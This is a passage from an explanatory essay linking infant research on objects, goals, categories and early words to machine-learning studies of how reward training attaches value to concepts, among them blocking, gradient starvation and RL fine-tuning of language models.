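|---|---|
| Judging which of two points is further away | 4.6% |
| Predicting what happens when a hand moves an object | 8.7% |
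| Tracking how points move | 17.4% |
| Outlining whole objects | 69.8% |

They warn against treating this as a clear order of development, because the tasks differ in difficulty and scoring. The full training corresponds to about 95 days of a baby's waking life, but they had no matching tests of children for comparison.

Infants and V-JEPA differ most noticeably on solidity. The drawbridge experiment suggests that infants combine solidity with permanence by 3.5 months, whereas V-JEPA gained permanence on all three benchmarks without a significant gain in solidity. Garrido and colleagues suggest that collisions and similar interactions may be rare in the training videos, that V-JEPA's clips may be too short, or that a learner may have to handle objects itself. They tested V-JEPA only after training, so the order in which it learned the other properties is unknown.

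The table also makes it harder to say when a learner has the concept of an object, because Aw and colleagues' model could predict how a pushed object would move long before it could outline objects well. A learner may not need an accurate outline to attach a reward to an object, but it does need a representation that stays the same as the object moves and goes out of sight. None of these studies tracked how such a representation develops during training in a model that eventually acquired it.

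## People, kinds and words in early childhood

Infants also learn early to treat some moving things as agents that act to reach goals. A person reaching for a cup wants it, unlike a ball rolling towards it. Much of what people care about concerns other people, so Turner and Pope's argument has to cover agents as well as objects.

### What a reaching hand is after

In 1998 the psychologist Amanda Woodward showed infants a person who repeatedly reached for one of two toys, such as a bear on the left rather than a ball on the right. After the infants had lost interest, she swapped the toys. The person then reached either left for the ball or right for the bear. Infants of 6 and 9 months looked longer when the person reached for the ball, even though the arm followed its old path (Woo, 2023, *Infants rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches*). A new goal seems to have surprised them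 more than a new movement.

Woodward rejects the simpler explanation that infants notice when a hand touches a different toy because hands draw attention to whatever they touch. One reason is that infants respond differently depending on whether the moving object shows signs of being animate. Five- and six-month-olds didn't react to the change of goal when a rod or a mechanical claw did the reaching. But they also didn't react when a metallic glove disguised the hand, so at that age the concept may still depend on what familiar hands look like.

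Younger infants also fail to recognise goals that take two steps. *Infants and toddlers leverage their understanding of action goals* (Woo, 2023) reports that when someone opens a box with a toy inside, toddlers and older infants infer that the person wants the toy, but younger infants don't. Infants' own behaviour has a similar limit, as some don't pull a blanket to bring a toy on it within reach, even though they are strong enough.

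Watching can teach infants something about goals before they can act on similar ones. This matters because the parallel above could mean that infants come to understand goals by pursuing their own. A learner that only watched would then lack the concept, and evidence from infants would have little bearing on video models. Woo tested the idea on three-month-olds, who can't yet reach for objects. They didn't expect a person to be reaching for an object rather than a place. But after watching a person go for the same object wherever it was, they treated that object as the person's goal.

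In *Will any doll do?*, Spaepen and Spelke (2007) studied how infants understand other people's goals. If someone reaches for an orange dump truck, a 12-month-old might take the person to want that particular truck, any orange dump truck, or any truck at all. The infants seemed to use a category at least as broad as "truck" or "doll". The experiments didn't measure infants' own goals, but if those work the same way, a baby who has enjoyed one pouch of juice may start out wanting pouches of juice in general.

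### Animals before dogs, but "dog" before "animal"

Saxe and colleagues' theory predicts that broad categories come first, and some evidence from infants supports this. In 1993 Jean Mandler and Laraine McDonough let infants handle a series of toys from one category and then gave them a toy from another. Nine- and eleven-month-olds examined a vehicle for longer after a series of animals. They also distinguished birds from aeroplanes, although the toys looked much alike. But infants in these experiments showed little sign of distinguishing dogs from rabbits or fish.

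Whether infants make broad or fine distinctions first depends partly on the test. Also in 1993, Paul Quinn and his colleagues showed photographs of cats to infants of three and four months, who then preferred to look at a dog. These infants were less than half the age of Mandler and McDonough's but made a finer distinction. They could have relied on details of the animals' faces without knowing anything else about cats. The broad distinction again came first when Quinn and Mark Johnson tested two-month-olds in a similar way. Those infants separated mammals from furniture, but not cats from other mammals.

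Children usually say "dog" before they say "animal" or "poodle", so their speech doesn't go from coarse to fine. This doesn't contradict the coarse-to-fine theory of concepts, because the words children say first depend on the words adults use and don't show when each concept formed. Adults pointing at a dog mostly call it a dog, because "animal" leaves out too much and "poodle" is more specific than the situation requires, so children hear the middle-level word most often.

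Many toddlers call cows, horses and other four-legged animals "dog". Some may not know a better word, but others may have attached this middle-level word to a broader concept. A child's first word for a category is therefore poor evidence of how broad her concept is. That breadth also matters for values, because a toddler whose concept covers all four-legged animals could become wary of sheep after one fright from a dog.

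### Why nouns come early

Infants understand some words long before they speak. In experiments Elika Bergelson and Daniel Swingley reported in 2012, infants aged 6 to 9 months looked towards foods and body parts when a parent named them. Most children say their first words around their first birthday. In English, these typically include names for parents, greetings, and nouns such as "ball" and "dog".

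In 1982 Dedre Gentner compared early vocabularies in six languages, including Japanese, Mandarin and Turkish, and found that nouns outnumbered verbs. She proposed that children already see many of the things nouns name as distinct, so they only have to match each word to a concept they already have. Verbs are harder because languages differ in which parts of an event the verb describes, and a child has to learn which parts her language includes. In English, a bottle "floats" into a cave, and the verb gives the manner of movement. In Spanish, it "enters" the cave, and the speaker can add that it was floating.

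Gentner's proposal is close to Wentworth and Lorell's inference that babies have found the likely meanings before they hear the words. Her proposal also implies that convergence should be stronger for objects than for actions and relations, since speakers of different languages agree more about what counts as a cup than about what counts as "entering".

More recent data mostly support the predominance of nouns. Wordbank, an open database, combines vocabulary checklists from the parents of tens of thousands of children, across dozens of languages. Most of these languages show a bias towards nouns, but it is weak in Mandarin. Twila Tardif had already found in the 1990s that toddlers in Beijing used at least as many verbs as nouns. Mandarin speakers often leave out nouns that are clear from the context, so their children hear proportionally more verbs. The speech children hear can therefore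 change the order in which they learn words, even if the concepts behind the nouns come early everywhere.

### An abstraction built from names

Some abstractions form in the other direction, from particular cases to a general rule. Colunga and Smith (2003), in *The emergence of abstract ideas*, describe one about names. An experimenter shows a child a new solid object and says "This is a dax". She then offers two more objects, one with the same shape and one of the same material, and asks which is also a dax. Children of 24 and 30 months choose the one with the same shape, which is called the shape bias. When the dax is a shape made of face cream or sand, they choose the one of the same material.

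Younger toddlers don't make this distinction, which becomes steadily clearer between 18 and 36 months. Over the same period, children go from needing many examples of each word to learning a word from one. They also become stricter about what can be a name. In an experiment by Woodward and Hoyne, 13-month-olds accepted a tone as the name of an object, but 20-month-olds accepted only words.

Colunga and Smith explain the shape bias in three steps. A child first connects "ball" with particular balls and "cup" with particular cups. She then learns from several balls of different materials that balls are round, and she learns the shape of cups in the same way. Finally, she generalizes across names and expects any name for a solid thing, even a name she has never heard, to refer to things of the same shape.

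The last step can be quick. Suppose that a learner at first considers every possible share of shape-based names equally likely. If k of the first n names turn out to go by shape, the probability that the next one will is

(k + 1) / (n + 2)

This is 83 per cent after nine out of ten. Most of the learning happens in the second step, because the learner needs several examples of each name to find out what the things with that name have in common.

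Colunga and Smith tested whether simple associations are enough to learn the general rule that solid things are named by shape. Each time their neural network received the word "ball", it also received the same pattern for shape and a new random pattern for material. They matched the training words to the first 300 object names that English-speaking children typically learn, including exceptions such as "soap", which names a solid thing by its material. They report that such networks do learn the rule. In 2002 Smith and other colleagues gave children similar training. They taught 17-month-olds the names of categories organized by shape, and over the following weeks these children learned object names outside the laboratory faster than other children did.

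Other psychologists think children need less help from words. Nancy Soja, Susan Carey and Spelke concluded from their experiment with solids and non-solids that two-year-olds already distinguish objects from substances and use this distinction to work out what a name means. Gil Diesendruck and Paul Bloom argue that children rely on shape because it is a good clue to what kind of thing an object is, whether or not anyone has named it.

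Even if Colunga and Smith are right, the shape bias doesn't show that the concept of an object comes from words. Infants expect hidden objects to persist before they can talk. Children learn a rule about names from the names they already know, so they learn it late. An early reward could not act on broad concepts of this sort because children would not have them yet.

### Learning words through a child's camera

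Researchers can test how much of this requires inborn concepts by training a general-purpose network on what one child saw and heard. Emin Orhan and Brenden Lake did this for vision alone in 2024, using about 200 hours of video from a camera on one child's head. They trained the networks without labels or built-in knowledge of objects. On average, the best networks reached about 70 per cent of the performance of a strong model trained on ImageNet, a large collection of sorted photographs. These networks learned broad categories, and training on two other children's recordings gave similar results.

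In the same year, Wai Keen Vong and colleagues added words. They used 61 hours of one child's recordings, paired video frames with what people said at the time, and trained a network to match them. The network turns each frame into a list of numbers v and each utterance into a list u. For frame i, the loss is

L = −ln [exp(vᵢ·uᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(vᵢ·uⱼ/τ)]

The sum covers all the utterances in the batch, and τ sets how strongly the loss depends on small differences. The loss is low when the frame fits its own utterance better than the others. A second term compares each utterance with the frames in the same way. The training data doesn't label which word in "do you want the ball" refers to which part of the picture, so the network has to learn this from many pairs of frames and utterances.

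In the test, the network had to choose which of four frames matched a word. It was right 61.6 per cent of the time across 22 common categories, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. CLIP, a model trained on huge numbers of captioned images from the web, scored only 66.7 per cent on the same test. Some of the test's categories, such as "floor" and "hand", are ambiguous because many frames show both, so the small gap doesn't mean that the child's recordings are nearly as useful as the web.

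Vong and Lake (2025), in *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning through a child's egocentric input*, checked whether the result depended on one child. They automatically transcribed about 500 hours of recordings from three children and trained separate networks for each child. On a test with 41 categories, where guessing would again score 25 per cent, the best networks scored 51, 49 and 43 per cent. The researchers noticed that the third child's parents often talked to each other about things the camera couldn't see, which may explain the lower score. A more sophisticated language component made little difference.

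They also found that a network trained on one set of the first child's videos recognized categories in videos it had not been trained on, with 57.1 per cent accuracy. But both sets came from the same home, so the network may have learned to recognize this family's ball and kitchen without learning to recognize balls and kitchens in general. The original network had done only modestly well on unfamiliar pictures of 64 categories.

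A larger study found almost no word learning. Lin, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *EgoBabyVLM*, trained models on 863 hours of BabyView and tested them on words from across the training vocabulary, both common and rare, with realistic and cartoon pictures. To find out why the models did badly, they compared BabyView with three other collections. They measured how much better the speech or captions fitted their own pictures than randomly chosen ones, on a scale from 0 to 1, and trained the same kind of model on similar amounts of each:

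| Training data | Fit between words and pictures | Score on nouns and adjectives |
|---|---|---|
| Children's head cameras (BabyView) | 0.012 | 53.4% |
| Adults' wearable cameras (Ego4D) | 0.017 | 50.2% |
| Instructional videos | 0.193 | 60.6% |
| Captioned photographs | 0.916 | 68.8% |

CLIP scored 87.3 per cent, where guessing would give 50 per cent. When Lin and colleagues moved three-quarters of the captions to the wrong photographs, the score fell only to 64.3 per cent, but when they shuffled all of them it fell to chance. A model can therefore learn despite a lot of irrelevant speech, as long as a fair share of its input clearly describes the picture. Everyday conversation around a baby seems to contain much less description than that.

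The two sets of results are compatible, because Vong and Lake tested common things in a familiar home, while Lin and colleagues tested a wide vocabulary in unfamiliar pictures. Together they suggest that a general learner can pick up a few dozen concrete categories from a child's surroundings, but doesn't yet connect words with concepts as broad as a child's.

Lin and colleagues present this as a large gap between models and children, which is true if the children are two-year-olds who can learn "dax" from one example. But a baby awake for ten hours a day accumulates 863 hours in less than three months, and three-month-olds aren't known to understand any nouns. Still, more data of the same kind might not help models much. When Vong and Lake added the rest of the first child's recordings, about 3.5 times as much as the original network had, accuracy on the 22 categories reached only 63.2 per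 cent. A child can also follow a speaker's gaze, handle the object, and remember what someone was talking about a minute ago, and Lin and colleagues suggest that models need similar abilities.

Naming may matter less for forming visual categories than for labelling them. In most of the comparisons by Lin and colleagues, training on words and pictures together didn't improve the part of the model that recognizes objects, and often made it worse. This fits Gentner's view that the concepts behind early nouns come before the words, although the result could also reflect a weakness of current training methods.

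### Whether infants prefer helpers

A child can learn a concept early without caring about it. The best-known evidence that infants already value something about agents comes from a 2007 study by Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Bloom. They showed infants a wooden shape with eyes that tried and failed to climb a hill. A second shape pushed it up from below, and a third pushed it down. When then offered the two shapes that had pushed, 14 of 16 ten-month-olds and all 12 six-month-olds reached for the one that had helped.

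The researchers also showed the infants the climber moving towards either the helper or the hinderer. Ten-month-olds looked longer when it approached the hinderer, as if they expected it to keep away, but six-month-olds didn't. The younger infants seemed to prefer the helper themselves without expecting the climber to prefer it too. Hamlin and her colleagues took their results as evidence that people evaluate others before they can talk, and said this ability may be an evolved foundation for morality.

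Later attempts to repeat the experiment gave mixed results, so 37 laboratories, with Hamlin among the researchers, ran it together. *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (2025) reports data from 567 infants aged 5.5 to 10.5 months. Among those who saw the climber, 49 per cent chose the helper. In a control version with a lifeless object on the hill, 56 per cent chose the character that pushed it up. Neither result differed reliably from chance. The paper concludes that the preference for helpers is weaker than researchers had thought, develops later, or doesn't exist.

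The laboratories used recorded videos instead of the original live show, which might have made the events less engaging. But 26 of the 28 infants in the 2007 experiments chose the helper, and a preference anywhere near that strong should have been obvious in several hundred infants. The new result is much better evidence about this test, but we can learn less from it about whether infants value helpfulness in people they know, such as a parent who fetches a toy.

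Newer evidence points the other way. In *Human newborns spontaneously attend to prosocial interactions* (2025), Geraci, Surian and colleagues showed five-day-old babies two looping animations side by side. In both, a ball appeared to struggle up a slope. A second ball pushed it to the top in one animation and to the bottom in the other. The babies looked at the helping for an average of 45.6 seconds and at the hindering for 30.1 seconds. Fourteen of the 18 babies looked longer at the helping, as did 14 of 18 new babies in a repeat of the experiment. Another group showed no overall preference when the ball on the slope never moved by itself.

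Hamlin, who co-led the study, told UBC Psychology in *Kindness counts* that the result could reveal something important about human nature. The babies had had little chance to learn about helping. But the control version also removed the first ball's attempts to climb, so the babies may have preferred to watch two things move in the same direction. In the first trial of the control, they looked longer at the downward push, which shows that simple movements can affect where newborns look. The researchers didn't repeat the control because Geraci moved to another university and lost access to newborns.

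Babies can also look at something without wanting it, so the two results could both be right. Newborns might find some movements more interesting without caring who helps, and six-month-olds might follow what an agent is trying to do without caring whether it succeeds. Turner and Pope's account is compatible with both possibilities. An inborn attraction to certain movements could direct a baby's attention to people before she has a concept of helping, and the concept would gain value only after help had repeatedly brought her something rewarding.

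## How reward attaches value to a concept

Byrnes argues that people can only like things they have a concept of. You can like football because you have learned the concept "football". You might enjoy some pattern of sights and sounds that you have never picked out as a distinct thing, but until you do, you can't like it or plan to get more of it.

Someone who loves two kinds of cat will probably love a third kind as soon as she meets one. Byrnes says that before the meeting she neither liked nor disliked the third kind, although she would have liked it if she had thought of it. Her reaction suggests that a new concept can start with some value, since it can share features with concepts that rewards have already shaped.

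### Which thought gets the credit

Reward can attach value to a concept only if the learner has the concept and it is active. Byrnes suggests that, as a first approximation, a reward attaches value to whatever thought is active when it arrives. For example, when he got his first smartphone, he took it out because he wanted to check Twitter. After a while, reaching into his pocket became appealing in itself, and he did it without knowing why.

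A rule this simple can credit the wrong thing. Byrnes retells a story from the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett, who felt butterflies in her stomach on a date, thought she had found love, and learned later that evening that she was coming down with flu. *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims*, a forum essay, describes a similar problem in artificial agents. If an agent makes a useless move shortly before a rewarding one, the algorithm will probably strengthen both moves.

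Byrnes adds that the brain may limit which kinds of credit a concept can get. Rats easily learn to freeze at a sound that comes before a shock, and to feel sick at a taste that comes before vomiting, but they don't easily learn the opposite pairings. The part of the brain that predicts nausea might receive signals about tastes but not about sights and sounds. If so, a concept could be familiar, strong and active at the right moment and still gain no value from a reward that has no connection to it.

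Timing matters too. If somebody punches you in the back while you are thinking about last night's television, your brain has to register the punch before it assigns blame for the pain. Otherwise, you would learn to expect back pain whenever you thought of the programme. The delay is much longer with food, since nausea puts people off whatever they tasted a few hours earlier. Byrnes cites evidence that neurons that represent tastes stay in a special chemical state for several hours after they fire, so for nausea he changes the rule to credit the neurons in this state.

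### The update for a single choice

A small model shows how much the strength of a concept matters. Suppose that a baby has to decide whether to approach something. Each concept i has an activity φᵢ, which measures how strongly she represents it at that moment, and a weight wᵢ, which measures its influence on her choice. She approaches with probability

p = σ(w·φ) = 1 / (1 + exp(−w·φ))

where w·φ = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …. If she approaches and receives a reward r, a policy-gradient algorithm, which adjusts an agent's choices directly from its rewards, changes each weight by

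Δwᵢ = η r (1 − p) φᵢ

Here η is the learning rate, and the factor 1 − p makes the change larger when she was unlikely to approach.

Suppose "juice pouch" has an activity of 1, while "sweet thing", a concept she is only beginning to form, has an activity of 0.1. Both η and r are 1, and both weights start at zero, so p is 0.5. After one sip, the weight on "juice pouch" rises by 0.5 and the weight on "sweet thing" by 0.05. The next time she sees the pouch, "juice pouch" adds 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 to w·φ, and "sweet thing" adds 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005. The weaker concept gets a tenth of the weight change but has only a hundredth of the effect on the decision, because its low activity reduces both the weight change and the amount that weight adds to w·φ.

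Her chance of approaching rises from 50 to 62 per cent, almost entirely because of "juice pouch". If "sweet thing" were the only active concept, the same rise would take about 115 rewarded approaches. If "sweet thing" had an activity of zero, its weight would never change, as Byrnes claims.

*Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims* objects that the claim "reward strengthens the actions that came before it" is nearly a tautology, since that is what the algorithm does. The third premise is more specific. It implies that if researchers can measure how strongly a learner represents each concept before any reward arrives, they should be able to predict which concept will gain the most.

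The ratio depends on the training algorithm. Adam, which is commonly used for language models, divides each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients, so both weights would change by about the same amount. The weaker concept would then have a tenth of the stronger one's effect instead of a hundredth.

### When reward also changes the concepts

The model above keeps the concepts fixed, but in a deep network, reward also changes the layers that compute them. The update pushes each activity φᵢ in proportion to its weight wᵢ, so a concept that has gained value also tends to become more active in similar situations. The same kind of compounding makes strong modes grow faster in Saxe's two-layer network. Reward can also build features that the network didn't have at the start.

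Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, worked out when later training favours features that earlier training built. They trained a simple linear network on one task, reset its output weights to a chosen size γ, and trained it on a second task until it made no errors. Many solutions fit the second task perfectly, and the network settles on the one with the lowest total cost. Using a feature to a small extent z costs about

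z² / (2√k)

If both layers started the first task with weights of the same size, then

√k = 2c(1 + √(1 + (β/c)²)) + γ²

Here c measures the size of those starting weights, and β is the weight that the feature had after the first task. Suppose c is 0.01 and γ is zero. The penalty for using a feature with a β of 1 is then about one-fiftieth of the penalty for using a feature that the first task didn't require. If γ is 10, the two penalties differ by only 2 per cent, because γ² is much larger than everything else in the formula.

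The third premise therefore holds in only some of these networks. Anguita and colleagues identify four kinds of behaviour, two of which don't depend on what the network learned first. They found that the same settings also affected how well image networks and small transformers generalized. Their second task trained networks on correct answers instead of rewards, so the theory applies to reward training only by analogy.

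### Why a newcomer gets less credit

The fourth premise says that a concept that carries value tends to keep it. A rule that the psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published in 1972 gives one reason. They wanted to explain how animals learn to expect an outcome, such as food or a shock, from the cues that come before it:

ΔVᵢ = αᵢ(R − ΣV)

Vᵢ is how much of the outcome the animal expects because of cue i, αᵢ is the learning rate for that cue, and R is the size of the actual outcome. The sum covers all the cues present, so the same error updates the value of each one. Once some cues predict the outcome well, little error remains to change the values of the others.

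In the late 1960s, Leon Kamin taught rats to expect a shock after a noise, then added a light to the noise and continued the shocks. When the light later came on alone, the rats showed hardly any fear. Other rats, trained only with the light and noise together, feared the light. Kamin called this effect blocking. When he made the shock stronger as he introduced the light, rats already trained on the noise did learn to fear the light, as they should if they learn from surprise.

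Suppose concept A already predicts 0.9 of a reward of 1 when concept B first appears alongside it, and both have a learning rate of 0.2. The first error is 0.1, so each concept gains 0.02. The next error is 0.06, so each gains 0.012. The gains keep shrinking and add up to 0.05 for each concept, so A ends at 0.95 and B at 0.05. If they had started together, each would have ended at 0.5. Raising only B's learning rate would let B gain more, up to a limit of 0.1.

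The first concept to predict a reward well removes the prediction error that other concepts would need to replace it. Byrnes therefore describes credit assignment as "finders keepers", and thinks it is related to blocking. V is only an expectation of reward, but in Byrnes's account, a person's learned expectations also determine which plans appeal to her.

The policy-gradient rule has a similar effect because it scales each update by 1 − p, where p is the probability of the action taken. If the concept "juice" already makes someone 95 per cent likely to approach, a new concept gains only a tenth as much from the next reward as it would at 50 per cent.

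However, this protection depends on the two concepts predicting the same thing. In the story of the chemist, "juice" is A and "sucrose" is B. Suppose every second glass of juice she drinks is now a sour kind with no sugar and no reward. "Juice" loses value with each sour glass, so there is an error when she drinks a sweet one, and that error raises the value of "sucrose". With the same learning rates as before, "sucrose" overtakes "juice" at the eighth sweet glass and eventually has all the value. In practice, she chooses what she drinks, so she may never drink enough sour juice for this to happen.

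The evidence for blocking is less solid than its place in textbooks suggests. In 2016 Elisa Maes and colleagues reported 15 experiments in which it failed to appear, although they closely followed published procedures. The arithmetic above applies to learners that share a single error among all their concepts, but animals may not always learn this way.

### Gradient starvation

Neural networks show a related effect even when two features are present from the start of training. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named it gradient starvation. Suppose one feature appears in every example of a class and another in only some. Once the network has learned the first feature, it gets most examples right, so little error remains for learning the second.

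Pezeshki and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, gave a formal definition. Let sᵢ be the strength of feature i in the training data, and let zⱼ* be the network's response to feature j at the end of training. Feature i starves feature j if

dzⱼ* / d(sᵢ²) < 0

When a network learns to separate two classes using a logarithmic loss, and two features of unequal strength overlap slightly across the examples, making one feature stronger leaves the network less responsive to the other. The proof of this result assumes an extremely wide network, whose internal features barely change during training.

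Pezeshki and colleagues also trained an image network to tell blond hair from dark hair in 162,000 photos of celebrities. Fewer than 1 per cent of the photos showed blond men, so gender was a useful clue to hair colour. The network was right 95 per cent of the time overall but only 40 per cent of the time for blond men, although their hair colour was visible. The researchers then added a penalty that discourages overly confident predictions. This left some error from which the network could learn other features, and accuracy for blond men rose to 83 per cent.

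Their experiment with coloured digits is harder to interpret. The network had to separate the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, and the colour of each digit matched the correct class 80 or 90 per cent of the time. When the researchers reversed the colours, accuracy fell from 91 to 24 per cent. But they had deliberately mislabelled a quarter of the digits, so the shapes could predict at most 75 per cent of the labels. Colour was the better clue during training, so a network could have learned to use it even without starvation.

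In blocking, Kamin's noise dominated because he introduced it first, whereas in starvation a strong feature dominates because the network learns it faster. Ivan Pavlov's earlier experiments with dogs were closer to the network case. When he introduced a strong cue and a weak one together, the dogs learned mostly about the strong one.

Pezeshki and colleagues point out that starvation can be useful when the dominant feature also works on new data, because ignoring weaker features keeps the network from fitting chance patterns in the training set. Similarly, if a reward first attaches to the concept the developer had in mind, starvation could help keep other concepts from gaining value.

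### Early, simple and available

A concept can be early (learned before others) without being simple (computable from the input in a few steps), and an early or simple concept may still be unavailable when a reward arrives. The policy-gradient rule contains only the activity φ, so being early or simple can affect the update only by changing how available a concept is or by giving it a head start.

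A feature can be available in a network before training. *What shapes feature representations?* (2020) reports experiments in which several features predicted the same label equally well. The trained networks tended to favour the feature that a probe could most easily detect in an untrained network.

Whether forming a concept early directly helps it gain value depends on when the rewards come. A child gets rewards while she is still forming concepts, so the concepts she has when she first tastes juice can gain value and then block later ones from doing the same.

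A language model usually gets its first reward only after pretraining. By then it has concepts of both juice and sucrose, and neither has gained value that could block the other. Learning one of them a hundred thousand steps before the other makes no direct difference. Blocking can still occur during the reward phase, when the first concept to gain value may limit how much value the others gain. But the order of learning in pretraining can affect which concept gains value first only if it left some concepts more strongly represented than others.

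### Whether early features are stronger

Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, tested this in networks trained to output several unrelated features of their input. In the simplest experiment, the input was a list of 32 zeros and ones. The easy feature was the value of one entry, and the hard feature was whether the sum of four other entries was odd. After training, the network computed both features correctly on new examples.

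The two features nevertheless had very different strengths. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) report in *Representation biases* that in a network of this kind, the easy feature accounted for more than 50 per cent of the variation in activity just before the output, and the hard feature for about 5 per cent. Both this variation and the effect of a single reward under the rule above are proportional to the square of a feature's activity. A reward that fitted both features equally well would therefore affect the next decision about ten times as much through the easy feature as through the hard one.

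Lampinen and colleagues trained some networks on the hard feature first to separate the effect of order from that of difficulty. This narrowed the gap, but the easy feature remained stronger. One reason is that a network can compute a hard feature in several ways, each of which leaves a different pattern of activity. For example, to check whether exactly one of two entries is 1, it can look for "either, but not both" or for "only the first, or only the second". When the researchers counted every pattern the four entries could produce, the gap disappeared in networks that learned the hard feature first, but not in those that learned both features together.

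Learning a feature early makes it stronger, and simplicity strengthens it further. Frequency also matters, since features present in 10 per cent of examples ended up weaker than equally difficult ones present in half of them.

Networks sometimes represent a concept more strongly than one they learned earlier. ResNets, a common type of image network, learned to recognize colours before shapes but represented shapes more strongly. In a different task, with three objects in each picture, they represented colours more strongly. Researchers would have to measure how strongly a network represents each concept before rewarding the network, since they couldn't safely infer this from when it learned the concept.

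Lampinen and colleagues also tested whether strength affects later learning. They trained new classifiers on the networks' activity to predict a label that matched the easy and hard features equally often. When both features were poor predictors, the classifiers used them about equally. As the features became more reliable, the classifiers relied more on the easy one. Gradient starvation would explain this, because once a classifier uses one reliable feature, little error remains to drive learning about the other. The experiment closely resembles attaching a reward to existing concepts, except that the classifiers learned from labels.

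With enough training on examples that require it, a weakly represented concept can gain as much influence over a decision as a strongly represented one. The researchers could reverse a network's answer about either feature, without affecting its answer about the other, by shifting its activity along that feature's direction. The hard feature needed a smaller shift, so the network must have become more sensitive to that direction, which made up for the weak signal.

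### Rewarding a pretrained language model

Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023) tested the third premise with actual rewards in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*. They used PPO, a policy-gradient method, to train GPT-2 to continue film reviews from their opening text. In one task, they rewarded positive text if the review had a rating above 6 out of 10, and negative text otherwise. The word "review" appeared before the rating if and only if the rating was above 6, so the model could earn just as much reward by using that word instead of the rating.

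Before this training, the researchers measured how easily a probe could learn to detect each feature from GPT-2's activity. They recorded how many bits were needed to transmit the correct labels using the probe, with fewer bits meaning the feature is easier to extract. They repeated this for several pairs of features. After the reward training, they tested the model on reviews that had only one feature of each pair. The easier the intended feature had been to extract, relative to the other, the more reward the model earned on these reviews. The measurements taken before training therefore helped predict which feature the model would use, as the third premise requires.

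The model could overcome this preference and learn to ignore the unintended feature when Cruz and colleagues included training examples in which that feature appeared alone. No such examples were needed when the intended feature was very easy to extract, but in three harder tasks these examples had to make up 1, 5 and 50 per cent of the training data. A model that learned to ignore the unintended feature didn't always learn to use the intended one. In the hardest of these tasks, with many such examples, the model seemed to learn to always write negative text.

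The experiments used small models and one pair of features at a time, and Cruz and colleagues left out runs where training had clearly failed. A response to a word or a rating in the prompt is also much simpler than a lasting value. Still, the result is direct evidence that rewards favour features a language model already represents in an easily usable form.

Pretraining can also affect the outcome by shaping what the model tends to do. *Select and Improve* (2026) finds that reward training can select among the problem-solving strategies in a model's pretraining data and match different strategies to different problems. It also cites evidence that training can amplify habits from pretraining even when the rewards are spurious. A policy-gradient algorithm can reward only behaviour that the model produces, so a concept that rarely influences its behaviour has few chances to gain credit, even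 if the model represents it strongly.

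## How inborn drives reach learned concepts

In people, the rewards come from inborn circuits that genes lay down before the brain has learned any concepts. A circuit that rewards sugar on the tongue is easy to explain, because the nerves from the taste buds enter the brain at a predictable place. But nearly everyone also comes to care about other people and to fear death, and no nerve carries a signal that means "my friend is lonely" or "this could kill me".

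### Turner's argument

Turner described this puzzle in *human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022). He compares it to building an AI that values trees. Its designers might want to reward it for the number of trees in its world model, but before training they don't know which parts of the network will encode "tree". For humans, the argument runs as follows:

1. A person's world model is probably in the cortex, which starts out with mostly random local wiring.
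2. The neurons that come to encode a concept such as "death" therefore differ from person to person, in ways that genes don't determine in advance.
3. An inborn circuit has to get its input from a place that genes can specify in advance.
4. Genes therefore can't specify a circuit that is active when a person thinks about death and inactive otherwise. The same goes for thoughts about family, status or being cheated.
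5. Values that involve such concepts must grow out of something simpler, such as crude sensory rewards and the brain's learning rules.

Turner accepts that genes influence values. For example, genes could specify a detector for cute faces because signals from the eye arrive at a fixed place. This detector could then trigger a reward.

If Turner is right, the fear of death needs another explanation. One suggestion in the discussion below his essay is that people work out that death would take away everything else they value. They would hate to have an arm turn into a balloon animal for the same reason, though evolution can't have prepared them for that. Children often have to learn from adults that death isn't a long sleep, which is hard to explain if the fear is innate.

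The step about location is open to question, because "person" may always form at roughly the same place relative to simpler visual concepts, and an inborn circuit could locate it there. Turner replies that people born blind also care about others, even though their brains are organized so differently that such a circuit would miss their concept of a person. But in 2020 Apurva Ratan Murty, Nancy Kanwisher and colleagues scanned people born blind while they felt 3D-printed faces and other objects. Faces produced a stronger response than the other objects in about the same region that responds when sighted people see faces.

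In 2017 Michael Arcaro, Margaret Livingstone and colleagues reported that monkeys raised without seeing faces didn't develop the usual face-selective areas. Genes may therefore influence where a concept forms without guaranteeing that it forms. Even if the region is predictable, it contains a huge number of neurons, and a circuit would still have to connect to the right pattern among them.

Another objection is that genes could identify a concept by examples. They might encode a few crude images of trees and connect a circuit to whichever neurons respond most strongly to those images. Turner thinks this is possible in theory but unlikely in practice. In 2022 he put the chance that inborn circuits have access to several interesting mental events at 8 per cent, then lowered it to 3 per cent later that year. He raised it to 30 per cent in October 2024 because of gradient routing, a method that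 lets developers choose which parts of a network each kind of training data can change. Genes might steer learning towards particular areas of the cortex in a similar way.

### Byrnes's alternative

Byrnes agrees with Turner about the cortex, but he gives inborn circuits a larger role. His *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026) divides the brain into a learning part, which includes the cortex and amygdala, and a steering part, which is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. The steering part contains rough detectors for things like scuttling spiders. These detectors can also respond to a centipede, and they don't respond to a spider that sits still.

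When a detector fires, it triggers a reaction, such as a racing heart. It also trains what Byrnes calls a short-term predictor. In a simple version, the predictor receives the activity of many cortical neurons, c, and estimates the strength of the reaction as ŷ = w·c. If the actual strength is y, the weights change by

Δw = η(y − ŷ)c

This has the same form as Rescorla and Wagner's rule, with a specific bodily reaction in place of a reward. Genes don't have to specify which neurons encode "spider", because the predictor learns which ones tend to be active when the reaction occurs. Its output can then trigger the reaction without the detector, so your heart races when somebody tells you there is a spider behind you.

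Byrnes applies the same idea to people. Inborn detectors for faces, voices and ways of moving all switch on one signal in the steering part. He calls this signal "thinking of a conspecific" (a member of the same species). A predictor learns to switch on this signal when you merely think about someone.

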